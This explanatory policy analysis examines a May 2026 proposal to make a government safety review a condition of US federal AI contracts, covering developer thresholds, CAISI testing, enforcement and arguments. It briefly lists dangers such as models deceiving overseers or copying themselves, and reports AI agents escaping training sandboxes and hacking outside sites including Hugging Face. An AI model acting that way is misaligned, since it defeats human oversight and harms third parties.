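# The proposal to make a safety review a condition of US government AI contracts

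## Background to the letter of May 2026

In May 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, asked President Trump to have government experts test frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day, before their public release. Under the plan the group's president set out in *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), a developer could hold federal contracts only if it completed the testing and received a "greenlight" for release. The administration did not adopt that condition. Trump's executive order of June 2 gives the government up to 30 days with a new model before launch (Fortune, 2026), but companies take part voluntarily.

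The letter came about five weeks after Anthropic, one of the leading developers, announced a model that it would not offer to the general public because the model could damage computer systems. It came one week after the first press report that the White House was considering vetting such models itself.

### Americans for Responsible Innovation

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, founded Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in late 2023. ARI is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that may lobby and does not have to name its donors. ARI's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* gives a partial list of donors, including Omidyar Network, Coefficient Giving, Inclusive Abundance Action and both founders. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended a grant to ARI of $3 million over two years as part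 of its work on risks from advanced AI. ARI takes no money from for-profit corporations or from outside the United States, but the rule on corporations does not cover their owners or employees.

Carson served two terms in the House and lost a Senate race in 2004. He later became Under Secretary of the Army and then president of the University of Tulsa, a post he left in May 2025 to lead ARI full time, according to Roll Call's *Brad Carson's latest role puts him in the fight over AI* (2026). In November 2026, McHugh's *Leading AI safety advocate likely to run for president* cited two people who knew of Carson's plans for a presidential campaign. One of them stressed that he had made no final decision.

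*Ten Principles for AI Policy*, an early document from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that policymakers should address AI risks through "voluntary market-shaping mechanisms" where they can, and gives government purchasing as its first example, ahead of standards. It also warns against over-regulation that would lose the United States its lead, and against letting industry dominate the advice that officials hear. Carson has sided with the states over Washington, opposing both Trump's order directing federal agencies to sue states with certain AI laws or withdraw their funding, and attempts in Congress to override those laws. The contract condition fits ARI's earlier preference for using government purchasing, but it goes much further than buying only from safe suppliers. It makes government business depend on whether a company may release a product to anybody at all, which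 is closer to licensing than to shaping a market.

Carson also has a connection, reported in the press, to money from an AI developer, but through a different organisation, Public First Action. Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded it in November 2025 as another 501(c)(4), and it campaigns for AI safeguards. Its network includes three super PACs, political committees that can spend without limit on campaign advertising but must disclose who funds them. One supports Democrats, one supports Republicans and the third is bipartisan.

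On February 12, three months before ARI's letter, Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action. According to a source quoted in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), the group had raised a total of $80 million by the end of June, and Anthropic had given nothing more. On July 21, ten weeks after the letter, Anthropic (2026) announced a second gift of $20 million. Public First Action may spend both gifts on public education and policy work, but not on influencing any candidate's election.

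Individuals at Anthropic gave without that restriction. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, donated $1 million of his own money to the bipartisan super PAC in May 2026, and five other employees gave more than $2 million between them, according to election filings reported in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). In April, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated that at least $5.5 million had passed through Public First Action to its super PACs from donors the group would not name, since Anthropic's restricted gift could not have paid for it. On the other side, Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours rapid AI development, had collected $75 million, with backing from the venture capital firm a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

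All of these gifts from Anthropic and its staff went to Public First Action or its super PAC, and ARI's own rule would have barred the two corporate donations. Carson connects the two organisations. When he signed the letter, a group he had co-founded had already taken $20 million from Anthropic, whose model prompted the letter. That is relevant to readers of the letter, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic had any hand in the proposal, which would have put Anthropic's own models under review along with everyone else's. The company's stated policy does overlap with ARI's, however. When it announced the second gift, Anthropic argued that governments should ultimately be able to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe.

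### Claude Mythos and its limited release

The model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. It was built as a general-purpose model, and its skill at attacking software grew out of its skill at writing and reasoning about code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human steering.

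Anthropic gave three examples of flaws that the maintainers had already fixed. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The model also found several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, and combined them so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the machine.

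This is a company's account of its own product, and some people in the industry were sceptical. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called the promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". But there was outside evidence of the model's abilities. Mozilla used a preview of it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model had a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking exercises that no model could complete before April 2025.

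The AI Security Institute also put Mythos into a simulated company network, where an attacker has to complete 32 steps to get from first reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimated that this would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The simulation was easier than a real target in some important ways, because nobody was defending the network and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them, and would not say whether it could break into well-defended ones. This was narrower than Anthropic's claim that AI models could now outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting flaws.

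Anthropic held the model back because it did not yet have safeguards that could reliably detect and block the most dangerous outputs. In the meantime, it wanted defenders to benefit first. Through Project Glasswing it gave access to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It also provided up to $100 million in usage credits. No law required any of this. Anthropic decided by itself that the model was too risky for general release, chose who would get it, and discussed its capabilities with US officials. By October 2026 it was offering later Mythos models to security professionals who qualified under a programme with three levels of access.

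On April 21 Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had been using Mythos since the day of the announcement, despite the restrictions. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's summary of the Bloomberg report, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (2026), one member worked for an outside contractor to Anthropic. The group guessed the model's online location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained in an earlier breach at Mercor, an AI training company. The users showed Bloomberg screenshots and gave a live demonstration, and they had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems, and The Next Web reported that the company had so far seen no evidence of any wider effect.

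David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was almost inevitable once thousands of people across dozens of companies could use the model. He thought China probably had access too, but the only evidence he offered was how easily the Discord group had got in. The episode made the danger that ARI's proposal addresses look more immediate, but it also exposed a limit of any review before release, because the group had gained access to a model that Anthropic had not released. Carson conceded in the letter that such reviews were "necessary but insufficient".

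### CAISI and its agreements with developers

The government already had an office that tested frontier models. The Commerce Department set it up in late 2023, under President Biden, as the US AI Safety Institute, and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its focus towards national security and American competitiveness. It is a technical office with no legal power to demand a model from a developer or to stop a release.

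CAISI has access to developers' models only through voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024, and MeriTalk reported that CAISI later renegotiated both to match the Trump administration's priorities. On May 5, 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* described their purpose as evaluating models before deployment and researching what frontier models can do and how to secure them.

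By the time of the letter, five of the largest American developers had agreed to some form of government testing. The administration could conclude that there was little need to compel companies that were already cooperating. Carson, of ARI, took the agreements as a sign that the industry itself no longer thought developers' own judgement was enough, and he thought the government could now add firmer requirements.

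### How the government buys AI

Federal agencies buy AI in several ways. An agency can sign a contract directly with a developer. It can also order through the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, which negotiates terms and prices with vendors in advance so that other agencies can buy from a common list. Many technology companies prefer to sell through resellers, which hold the federal contract and handle the paperwork. An agency that already rents computing from Amazon, Microsoft or Google can often add an AI model to its cloud account. Private customers also use this route. For example, participants in Project Glasswing could access Mythos through all three companies' cloud platforms as well as directly from Anthropic.

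Most of these purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the common rulebook for federal buying, which covers how agencies run a competition, which companies are eligible and what standard clauses go into a contract. Individual agencies add their own supplements, and the Defense Department also signs some research and prototype agreements outside the FAR. ARI's proposed condition might not reach the developer when an agency buys through a reseller or a cloud company, because the developer may have no contract with the government. In that case, the condition binds the developer only if the seller has to pass it along to its suppliers, which procurement specialists call flow-down.

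### From May 4 to May 11, 2026

The first press report of White House plans to vet frontier models appeared on Monday, May 4. CAISI's three new agreements followed on Tuesday. On Wednesday Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, previewed an executive order on the release of advanced models. MacKenzie wrote in *ARI applauds White House Move to Oversee AI* that the order could require companies to get government approval before a release. In the same statement, Carson welcomed the news but said that "voluntary commitments will not cut it" and asked for mandatory standards and audits.

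That Wednesday, Whitford (2026) observed in *US relationship with frontier AI developers takes the spotlight* that the administration was already using federal contracts to influence developers while it expanded voluntary testing. The two efforts were separate, and a company's standing as a supplier did not depend on whether it let CAISI test its models or on what CAISI found.

Carson sent his letter proposing to make a safety review a condition of government AI contracts to Trump on Monday, May 11, with copies to Hassett, Vice President JD Vance, the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios. The order was not yet final, and Carson was responding to press accounts and Hassett's remarks, so he wrote of the administration's "reported" intent to screen models. He had reason to think that the White House was considering requiring approval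 before release, and he was trying to settle how it would work before the order was signed.

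## What the letter asks for

In the letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) set out which developers the government should review, which dangers it should test for, who should do the testing, and how to enforce the result. Carson also proposed incident reporting and some safeguards against abuse. Most of these recommendations are a few sentences long, with some terms precise and others barely sketched.

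### Which developers would face review

Carson proposed two tests, and a developer that met either one would face review. The spending test applies to developers that spent $100 million or more on computing power for training frontier models in the preceding 12 months. The revenue test applies to frontier model developers that earn $500 million or more a year from AI products and services. The government would add up the figures of affiliated companies so that none could avoid review by restructuring. Carson expected limits this high to spare startups and what he called "small tech".

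Lawmakers had used the $100 million figure before. SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in September 2024, was amended late to cover only models that cost at least $100 million in computing to train. New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier models, also had a $100 million floor at first, but legislators removed it in March 2026, according to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. ARI's threshold is harder to avoid than SB 1047's because it adds up a company's spending on all its frontier models over a year. A developer that trained three models at $60 million each in a year would still be covered.

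### Why companies rather than models

The argument for choosing companies comes from *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), which Carson cites. Dean Ball co-wrote it before he joined the White House science office as an adviser, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. They argue against laws that apply to a model once its training uses more than a fixed amount of computing, usually 10^26 arithmetic operations.

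SB 1047 had a threshold of this kind. Shortly before the veto, OpenAI released the first version of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The model did better the more computing it used while answering, which a threshold based on training ignores. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it was almost certainly below the threshold. The threshold also covers too many models over time, because computing gets cheaper and ordinary models start to cross it. Maldonado reports that Grok 3 was the first model above 10^26 operations, in February 2025, and that the research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above that level by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

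Ball and Ramakrishnan objected to covering models based on dangerous abilities instead of proxies, because experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. They added that if finding a dangerous ability brings a model under regulation, a developer has a reason not to look for one. The administration nevertheless took this approach in June with Executive Order 14409, which covers models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* points out that at least part of the evaluation will therefore happen out of public view. Under ARI's tests, by contrast, a developer could tell from its own accounts whether it was covered.

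Ball and Ramakrishnan's other main point was that many of the risks do not come from any single model. A spy might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that keep models under control. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large one. They compared AI developers with banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. It makes sense for drug law to focus on the product, because a drug that has already shipped does not usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does later.

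Carson adopted only part of this. Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted both the trigger and the duties to centre on the company, and they took no position on how strict the duties should be. ARI's plan selects developers by size but then reviews each of their models before release, which looks more like drug approval. It therefore requires deciding what counts as a new model, which Ball and Ramakrishnan had hoped to avoid. This is difficult because developers constantly adjust existing models, combine them and add software around them. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested that developers report at regular intervals and before any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability, whether or not anyone would call the result a new model. Under ARI's plan, someone would have to decide which updates need a new clearance, and Carson did not say how.

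His spending test also has an accounting problem, because someone has to decide which computing counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample legal text sets the trigger at more than $1 billion a year of spending on all advanced AI research and development. ARI's threshold is $100 million, and it covers only computing for frontier training. Suppose a developer spends $70 million on the run that produces its final model, $25 million on runs that it abandons, and $15 million on a larger "teacher" model whose outputs it uses for training. The total is $110 million if all three count, but only $70 million, which is below the threshold, if just the final run does. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) favours the broader count, because developers could otherwise leave much of their work out of the total and escape oversight.

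Both of ARI's tests also depend on the term "frontier model", which Carson did not define. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) offers one definition, which covers general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability benchmarks. Adopting it would reintroduce some measurement of models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan tried to answer two objections to company-based rules. The first is that a developer might evade them by dividing its spending among several companies. They thought this manageable, because banking and labour law already have ways of treating related companies as one, and with so few developers at the frontier, a sham division would be easy to spot. The second is that small companies may also build dangerous models. They found this more worrying and admitted that they had no very good answer for models behind the frontier. *The California Report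 on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) opposed general developer-level thresholds for this reason, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. It also advised against using training compute alone as a threshold.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had made a similar complaint less than three weeks before the letter. On April 22, its essay *After Mythos* criticised existing schemes for being "largely entity-level in scope". Dangerous abilities also spread through published research, through models that anyone can download, and through distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another's. A rule for large companies can be combined with measures against these other routes, so the essay and the letter do not flatly contradict each other, but Carson proposed no such measures in May.

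### California's law and ARI's later test

Godoy's Reuters article, *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*, described California's threshold as similar to ARI's. The two share a number but work differently. The 2025 California law (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) creates two levels. A company that trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" and has some basic duties, such as reporting serious incidents. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it launches a model.

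California requires companies to meet the computing threshold in every case and uses revenue to decide which of them have heavier duties. It counts revenue from any business, while ARI would count only revenue from AI. Analysts for a California State Assembly committee wrote that the revenue threshold started at $100 million and rose to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns. According to Maldonado, Illinois, the amended New York law and a bipartisan draft bill in the House use California's definition. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, but lets a developer argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

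Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) narrowed its test in August 2026. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes federal legislation that would cover a developer only if it has trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10^26 operations and has also spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. The plan drops the revenue test and requires every covered developer to meet the compute threshold. A developer that spent $150 million on several models, each below 10^26 operations, would therefore face review under the May letter but not under the August plan.

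In May, Carson warned that thresholds based on a model's characteristics could become obsolete. Three months later his organisation, ARI, proposed a threshold of 10^26 training operations. ARI wanted to limit the law to a handful of well-resourced developers, and only the largest training runs reach that number. It conceded that computing power is an imperfect guide to capability, so it asked for a regulator to revise the number on a fixed schedule and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities.

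Four invented firms show where the tests differ.

| Invented firm | ARI's letter (May 2026) | California's SB 53 | ARI's plan (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy spender: $300 million on frontier training compute, $20 million in revenue, one model above 10^26 operations | Covered | Basic duties only | Covered |
| Split group: three affiliates, each paying $40 million for frontier training compute and earning $200 million from AI; one of them trains a model above 10^26 operations | Covered | Full duties | Unclear |
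| Application seller: $800 million from AI software built on other companies' models, no frontier training | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Cheap model's maker: $15 million on training, $5 million in revenue, a very capable model at 3 × 10^25 operations | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The heavy spender is the best argument for ARI's spending test. A new company with rich investors can build a frontier model long before it has many customers, and California would not yet require it to publish a safety framework. The letter covers the split group because the group's combined spending is $120 million and its combined revenue is $600 million. California also adds up affiliates' revenue. ARI's August definition has no rule on affiliates, so whether it covered the group would depend on whether the regulator attributed all $120 million to the company that trained the model.

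The application seller is not covered because Carson limited the revenue test to frontier model developers. Godoy's summary omits that limit and refers to companies that make at least $500 million a year from AI, which would include the seller. The proposal could still affect the seller's products indirectly, since its model suppliers would probably face review.

The last firm's model might be as dangerous as the heavy spender's, particularly if the firm had distilled it from a frontier model, but none of the three tests would catch it. The European threshold would catch it, at least until the firm rebutted the presumption. The classified cyber benchmark in Executive Order 14409 might also catch it, although the firm could decline to take part. ARI's letter would protect small developers from paperwork but would miss this case.

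### The dangers and the reviewers

According to press reports, the White House was focusing on cyberattacks. Carson agreed with that priority and asked the White House to also cover, at a minimum, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive (CBRNE) weapons. He cited Kumar and colleagues (2025), who found serious safety gaps in this area across ten language models.

He suggested only considering a second group of dangers. It included models that act harmfully on their own, deceive their overseers, or copy themselves and acquire resources. It also included manipulation and influence operations, the automation of AI research, and high-impact uses of a model inside the company that built it. These would be much harder to write into a contract than a test of hacking skill. A review before release is also poorly suited to the last two, because a developer can use a model on its own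 research for months without releasing it. By August, ARI had moved automated research, manipulation and loss of control onto the list that every covered developer would have to address, and had extended the definition of "deployment" to include internal use.

Carson wanted Congress to eventually create a dedicated agency for the reviews. Until then, he wanted the administration to draw on CAISI's expertise and record of evaluations. He also suggested that officials consider a role for the national laboratories, many of which have cybersecurity researchers.

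Godoy reported that CAISI would take the lead on developing mandatory requirements. For the review itself, the letter asks only that CAISI have "at a minimum, a technical-advisory role", supplying test support, methods and advice on standards. Carson never named the official or body that would decide whether a model could be released.

### Three steps of enforcement

Carson listed three steps that he thought would make the system enforceable immediately. Whether a president can take them without Congress is a separate legal question. The three steps would affect developers quite differently.

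The letter first asks the president to direct NIST and CAISI to develop test methods, benchmarks and standard formats for disclosing results. NIST reported that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations by May 5, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers could see what the models were able to do. Better methods would make results easier to compare, but this step alone would not require any developer to submit a model for testing.

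The second step, the contract condition, depends on the first because developers would have to complete an evaluation based on CAISI's methods. A developer could still refuse the review and release its model, but the prospect of losing federal contracts would put pressure on it to comply.

The third step is compulsory reporting under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president broad powers over industry for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two parts of the act. Title I lets the president put government orders ahead of others and, more controversially, make companies accept contracts. Title VII, the part Carson chose, is for gathering information. President Biden used it in an order, since rescinded, that made AI companies report on their training activities, model weights and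 adversarial test results.

Carson would require reports only on cyber and CBRNE risks that bear on national defence. The government would learn about a dangerous model but have no say over its release. However, the duty could cover developers that sell nothing to the government, which the contract condition could not reach. Congress has to keep renewing the act. The extension in force when Carson wrote ran through September 2026, and the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included another in its text for a stopgap funding law.

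For the longer term, Carson asked for an enforcement office in the Commerce Department. It could fine developers for administrative violations and refer misleading statements to the Federal Trade Commission and wilful crimes to the Justice Department. He also urged Trump to work with Congress to put the whole system into law, because the next president could easily reverse an executive order.

### A greenlight or a pass

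Under Carson's condition, a developer must have both completed the evaluation and received "a greenlight for release". Godoy reasonably shortened this to a requirement that companies pass the review to be eligible for contracts.

A pass suggests a score against a known standard, whereas the person deciding on a greenlight could also take other things into account. Reviewers might find that a model has a dangerous skill and still clear it once the developer adds safeguards. They might also finish testing and leave the developer waiting. The developer would not have failed any test, but it would not meet the condition without a greenlight, so a long delay could hurt it as much as a refusal.

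Carson's wording is also hard to apply to a model that its developer holds back, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. On a strict reading, the company would lack a greenlight for Mythos and could lose contracts for being careful. But if limited releases need no greenlight, a developer could avoid the review by giving a dangerous model to a few hundred large customers and calling the launch limited. The condition needs a definition of release, and perhaps a separate clearance for restricted access.

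### Incident reporting

Carson wanted incident reporting to accompany the review. He cited Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) as evidence that a serious security incident can happen whether or not a developer has released its model. He therefore wanted the reporting system to cover both released and unreleased models. He also wanted it to cover "near misses", incidents that could have caused harm but did not.

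This is broader than California's rule. Under SB 53, a frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unauthorised access counts only when it involves the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and results in death or injury. In Carson's example, the Discord group got to Mythos by guessing its online location, and no injuries are known, so California's rule would probably not have required a report.

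Unlike California, Carson did not set a deadline for reports, define an incident or say who should receive the reports. He also did not make incident reporting part of the contract condition. He returned to the subject on July 30 in a joint letter about an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In it, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its co-signers called for an investigation that could support clear rules on disclosing incidents, internal capabilities and testing.

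### Safeguards against abuse

Carson saw that officials might misuse a power to clear models, and he proposed three kinds of protection. The first was expertise. The White House reportedly planned to rely on technical experts from leading AI companies, which Carson thought sensible because they know the technology best. He asked the White House to also include academics and independent research organisations, so that the system would not depend entirely on the companies it governed. The Commerce Department would also study what a market of independent testing firms would need.

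To address conflicts of interest, Carson suggested that reviewers from a government body recuse themselves when that body was in a lawsuit, contract dispute or enforcement action against the developer. Such disputes were a current concern because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened Anthropic in February with the Defense Production Act over the terms of its military contract. As Carson worded the rule, a dispute with the Pentagon would remove Pentagon reviewers but not those from Commerce. He suggested no equivalent rule for company experts who might review a competitor's model, which is surprising because he had just endorsed their involvement.

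The remaining safeguards concern openness. The government could keep a public catalogue of its test methods and findings, arranged so that readers could compare developers on each type of danger, leaving out trade secrets and material that could endanger the public. Carson also suggested classified reports to Congress, annual public reports, and audits by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress. These measures might expose an unfair decision afterwards, but none of them would let a developer get it changed.

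### Terms still to settle

The letter's most important omission is a standard for passing the review. Carson named the dangers but did not say what level of risk would be unacceptable, or whether reviewers should judge a model with its safeguards switched on. In *After Mythos*, ARI had recommended safety cases, in which a developer presents structured evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The letter does not mention requiring them, though that might have given reviewers something definite to accept or reject.

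The letter also sets no time limit. King & Spalding cite a Politico report that a May draft of the executive order contemplated a voluntary review period of 90 days, and the final order allows up to 30. For a developer in a close race with competitors, that difference could matter more than the content of the tests. Carson does not say whether a model would count as cleared if the government missed a deadline.

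He included no appeal, so a developer refused a greenlight under the May proposal would have had to look for a remedy in ordinary procurement or administrative law. By August, ARI had proposed a limit on the government's power in emergencies. Under its plan for legislation, an order halting a developer's work would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

Federal contracts often run for several years, and agencies may already have built a developer's models into their work. The condition might apply only to new contracts, to renewals as well, or to all contracts, including existing ones, at once. The last option would put the most pressure on developers but also do the most damage to agencies, which might have to replace a working system at short notice because of a model they had never bought.

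That could happen only if one uncleared model barred a company's other products, and the letter can be read either way on this point. Suppose a developer sells an older, cleared model to the Treasury and then releases a new model to the public without clearance. If clearance applies to each model separately, the Treasury can keep buying the old one, and the developer loses only the chance to sell the new one to the government. If clearance applies to the whole company, the developer loses the Treasury contract too. Carson's emphasis on regulating developers suggests the company-wide reading, as does Godoy's summary. The model-by-model reading would be easier to defend as an ordinary rule about what agencies may buy, but it would do much less to stop a dangerous public release.

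A developer with no federal business would have no contract to lose on either reading, so it could meet the spending test, decline the review and still release its model. Until Congress created the enforcement office Carson wanted, the developer's only binding duty under his plan would be to report under the Defense Production Act.

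## The case for tying contracts to a review

Carson gave his reasons for the contract condition in scattered sentences of the May letter, and ARI had already argued part of the case three weeks earlier in *After Mythos*. In its strongest form, the argument has five premises:

1. Some frontier models can do grave harm once their developers release them.
2. A developer that holds such a model back does so by choice, and its rivals need not make the same choice.
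3. Developers can leave the voluntary agreements under which the government tests their models.
4. The executive branch already decides which companies it buys from, so the president can use contracts to enforce a review without waiting for Congress.
5. The government should not buy from a company whose model has failed the government's own security test.

Supporters conclude that a developer should have to complete a review and receive clearance before it can hold federal contracts.

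The premises about danger, rivals and voluntary agreements support compulsory testing of any kind, and would support a licensing law just as well. Only the last two premises are about contracts, and Carson never stated the fifth, that failing a review makes a company a bad supplier. Americans for Responsible Innovation's letter does not argue for it either. The letter lists the contract condition under enforcement, as a way to put pressure on developers. Without the fifth premise, the case for choosing contracts over some other penalty is much weaker.

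### Danger, restraint and voluntary agreements

In May the main evidence of danger was Claude Mythos Preview, but there was more by the autumn. In July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, and the Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) described agents from leading developers escaping their training sandboxes and breaking into outside websites. These incidents make the danger hard to dismiss, but they also complicate the case for a review before release, because a check timed to the public launch comes too late if an agent escapes during training.

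The harm from a model's release also depends on how the developer releases it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards or cut off customers when it discovers a problem. Once the weights are published, anyone can keep a copy, and the company can no longer do either. The case for reviewing models before release is therefore strongest for downloadable ones, but some of the companies that publish them, such as China's DeepSeek, are unlikely to want US government contracts.

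Americans for Responsible Innovation called Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos responsible but "ultimately voluntary", and expected several competitors to have similar models within weeks or months. As an example of a company acting differently, it cited OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex. The model was rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under OpenAI's own policy, and critics alleged that the company released it without some of the safeguards the rating called for. Whether the allegation is correct depends on how the policy is interpreted, which is currently up to OpenAI.

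Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) provides broader evidence. It covered a July report by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has long pushed for AI regulation, which found that the largest developers had weakened key safety commitments as their models improved. The institute gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing marks. Because the institute wants regulation and chose the criteria, the exact grades deserve some caution. Still, the gap between the highest and lowest grades supports ARI's point that one company being careful is little evidence that another will be. On the other side, an OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press in September that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, which suggests that rivals do sometimes hold back, although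 nothing requires them to.

The premise about voluntary agreements is legally correct, because CAISI cannot make a developer sign an agreement or stay in one. It is weaker as a description of what developers were doing in May 2026. Carson gave no example of a developer leaving an agreement, and the number of participating companies had just risen from two to five. The Future of Life Institute's findings are only indirect evidence, because they concern pledges that companies wrote for themselves.

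A contract condition would not fully solve this problem either, because a developer could still refuse a review if it was willing to lose federal business. The more that business is worth to the developer, the stronger its reason to accept the review.

### Why use contracts

Carson wanted a system that was "immediately enforceable", and contracts were an obvious option because, as Whitford had noted, the administration was already using them to influence developers. But a contract condition could not have taken effect immediately, because CAISI would first have had to settle its test methods, and agencies would have had to write the new terms into their contracts. Speed is therefore a reason to use contracts as a stopgap until Congress passes the law Carson also wanted, provided the president has the legal power to impose the condition.

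It also assumes that the president had no quicker tool. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If so, officials had found ways to hold models back without a contract condition or a new law, which weakens the claim that contracts were needed. But supporters could argue instead that a condition tied to published tests would be fairer to developers than pressure with no stated criteria. That argument would require them to supply the passing standard that Carson left out.

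The premise about failed tests holds in some cases. No agency should want to buy a model that leaks its users' data, or one whose developer has such poor security that a foreign spy could tamper with it. But Carson's reviewers would mostly measure how much a model could help someone attack computer systems or build weapons. A model might fail because it is extremely good at finding flaws in software, a skill the government's own defenders need. If reviewers decided that a model was too dangerous for the public, the Defense Department might still want it, under tight restrictions, to check its own networks. Carson's condition has no exception for this, so the government could lose access to a developer just when that developer had the most useful product to sell.

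Supporters could add an exception for restricted government use. They could also reply that public money should not reward a company for releasing a dangerous model against the government's advice. This objection to the company's conduct would hold whatever the quality of its product. It is a better reason for denying contracts, but it covers fewer cases, because it applies only to a developer that releases a model without clearance, not to one that is holding its model back while it waits for an answer.

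A developer that declines the review has not failed it, so the government needs a separate reason to refuse it a contract. A buyer can reasonably insist on inspecting what it buys, but it is harder to justify inspecting a different product that the company sells to others, unless the aim is to influence those sales. In that case, the argument is about regulating the industry and depends little on the government's interests as a customer.

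### The letter from Trump's allies

Like Carson, the conservative group Humans First asked Trump for mandatory review that month. It organised a letter with more than 60 signers, including Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Amy Kremer, the group's chairwoman and a longtime Tea Party activist. Around three dozen of the signers were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. The group sent the letter to Trump on May 15, and it became public on May 18.

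The signers wanted the government to be able to block releases. In the passages quoted in Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*, they compared powerful AI with nuclear systems and aviation, and supported "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" before developers deploy potentially dangerous models. Bannon told Axios that "we must have mandatory testing and government approval". The signers asked for an executive order requiring this, but the quoted passages don't mention contracts.

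Their demand went further than Carson's contract condition, which would not stop a release. Someone who thinks frontier models are comparable to nuclear systems would probably find that condition too weak, since a reactor needs a license even if its operator sells no electricity to the government. The letter is good evidence that some of Trump's supporters wanted mandatory review, but it is not an endorsement of ARI's way of enforcing it.

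The two campaigns overlapped. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI among the signers of the Humans First letter, and he later joined Carson in signing the July 30 letter on the Hugging Face incident. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute and Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies also signed the Humans First letter. Third Way, a centre-left think tank, has its own plan for mandatory vetting, so the idea had backers well outside Trump's movement.

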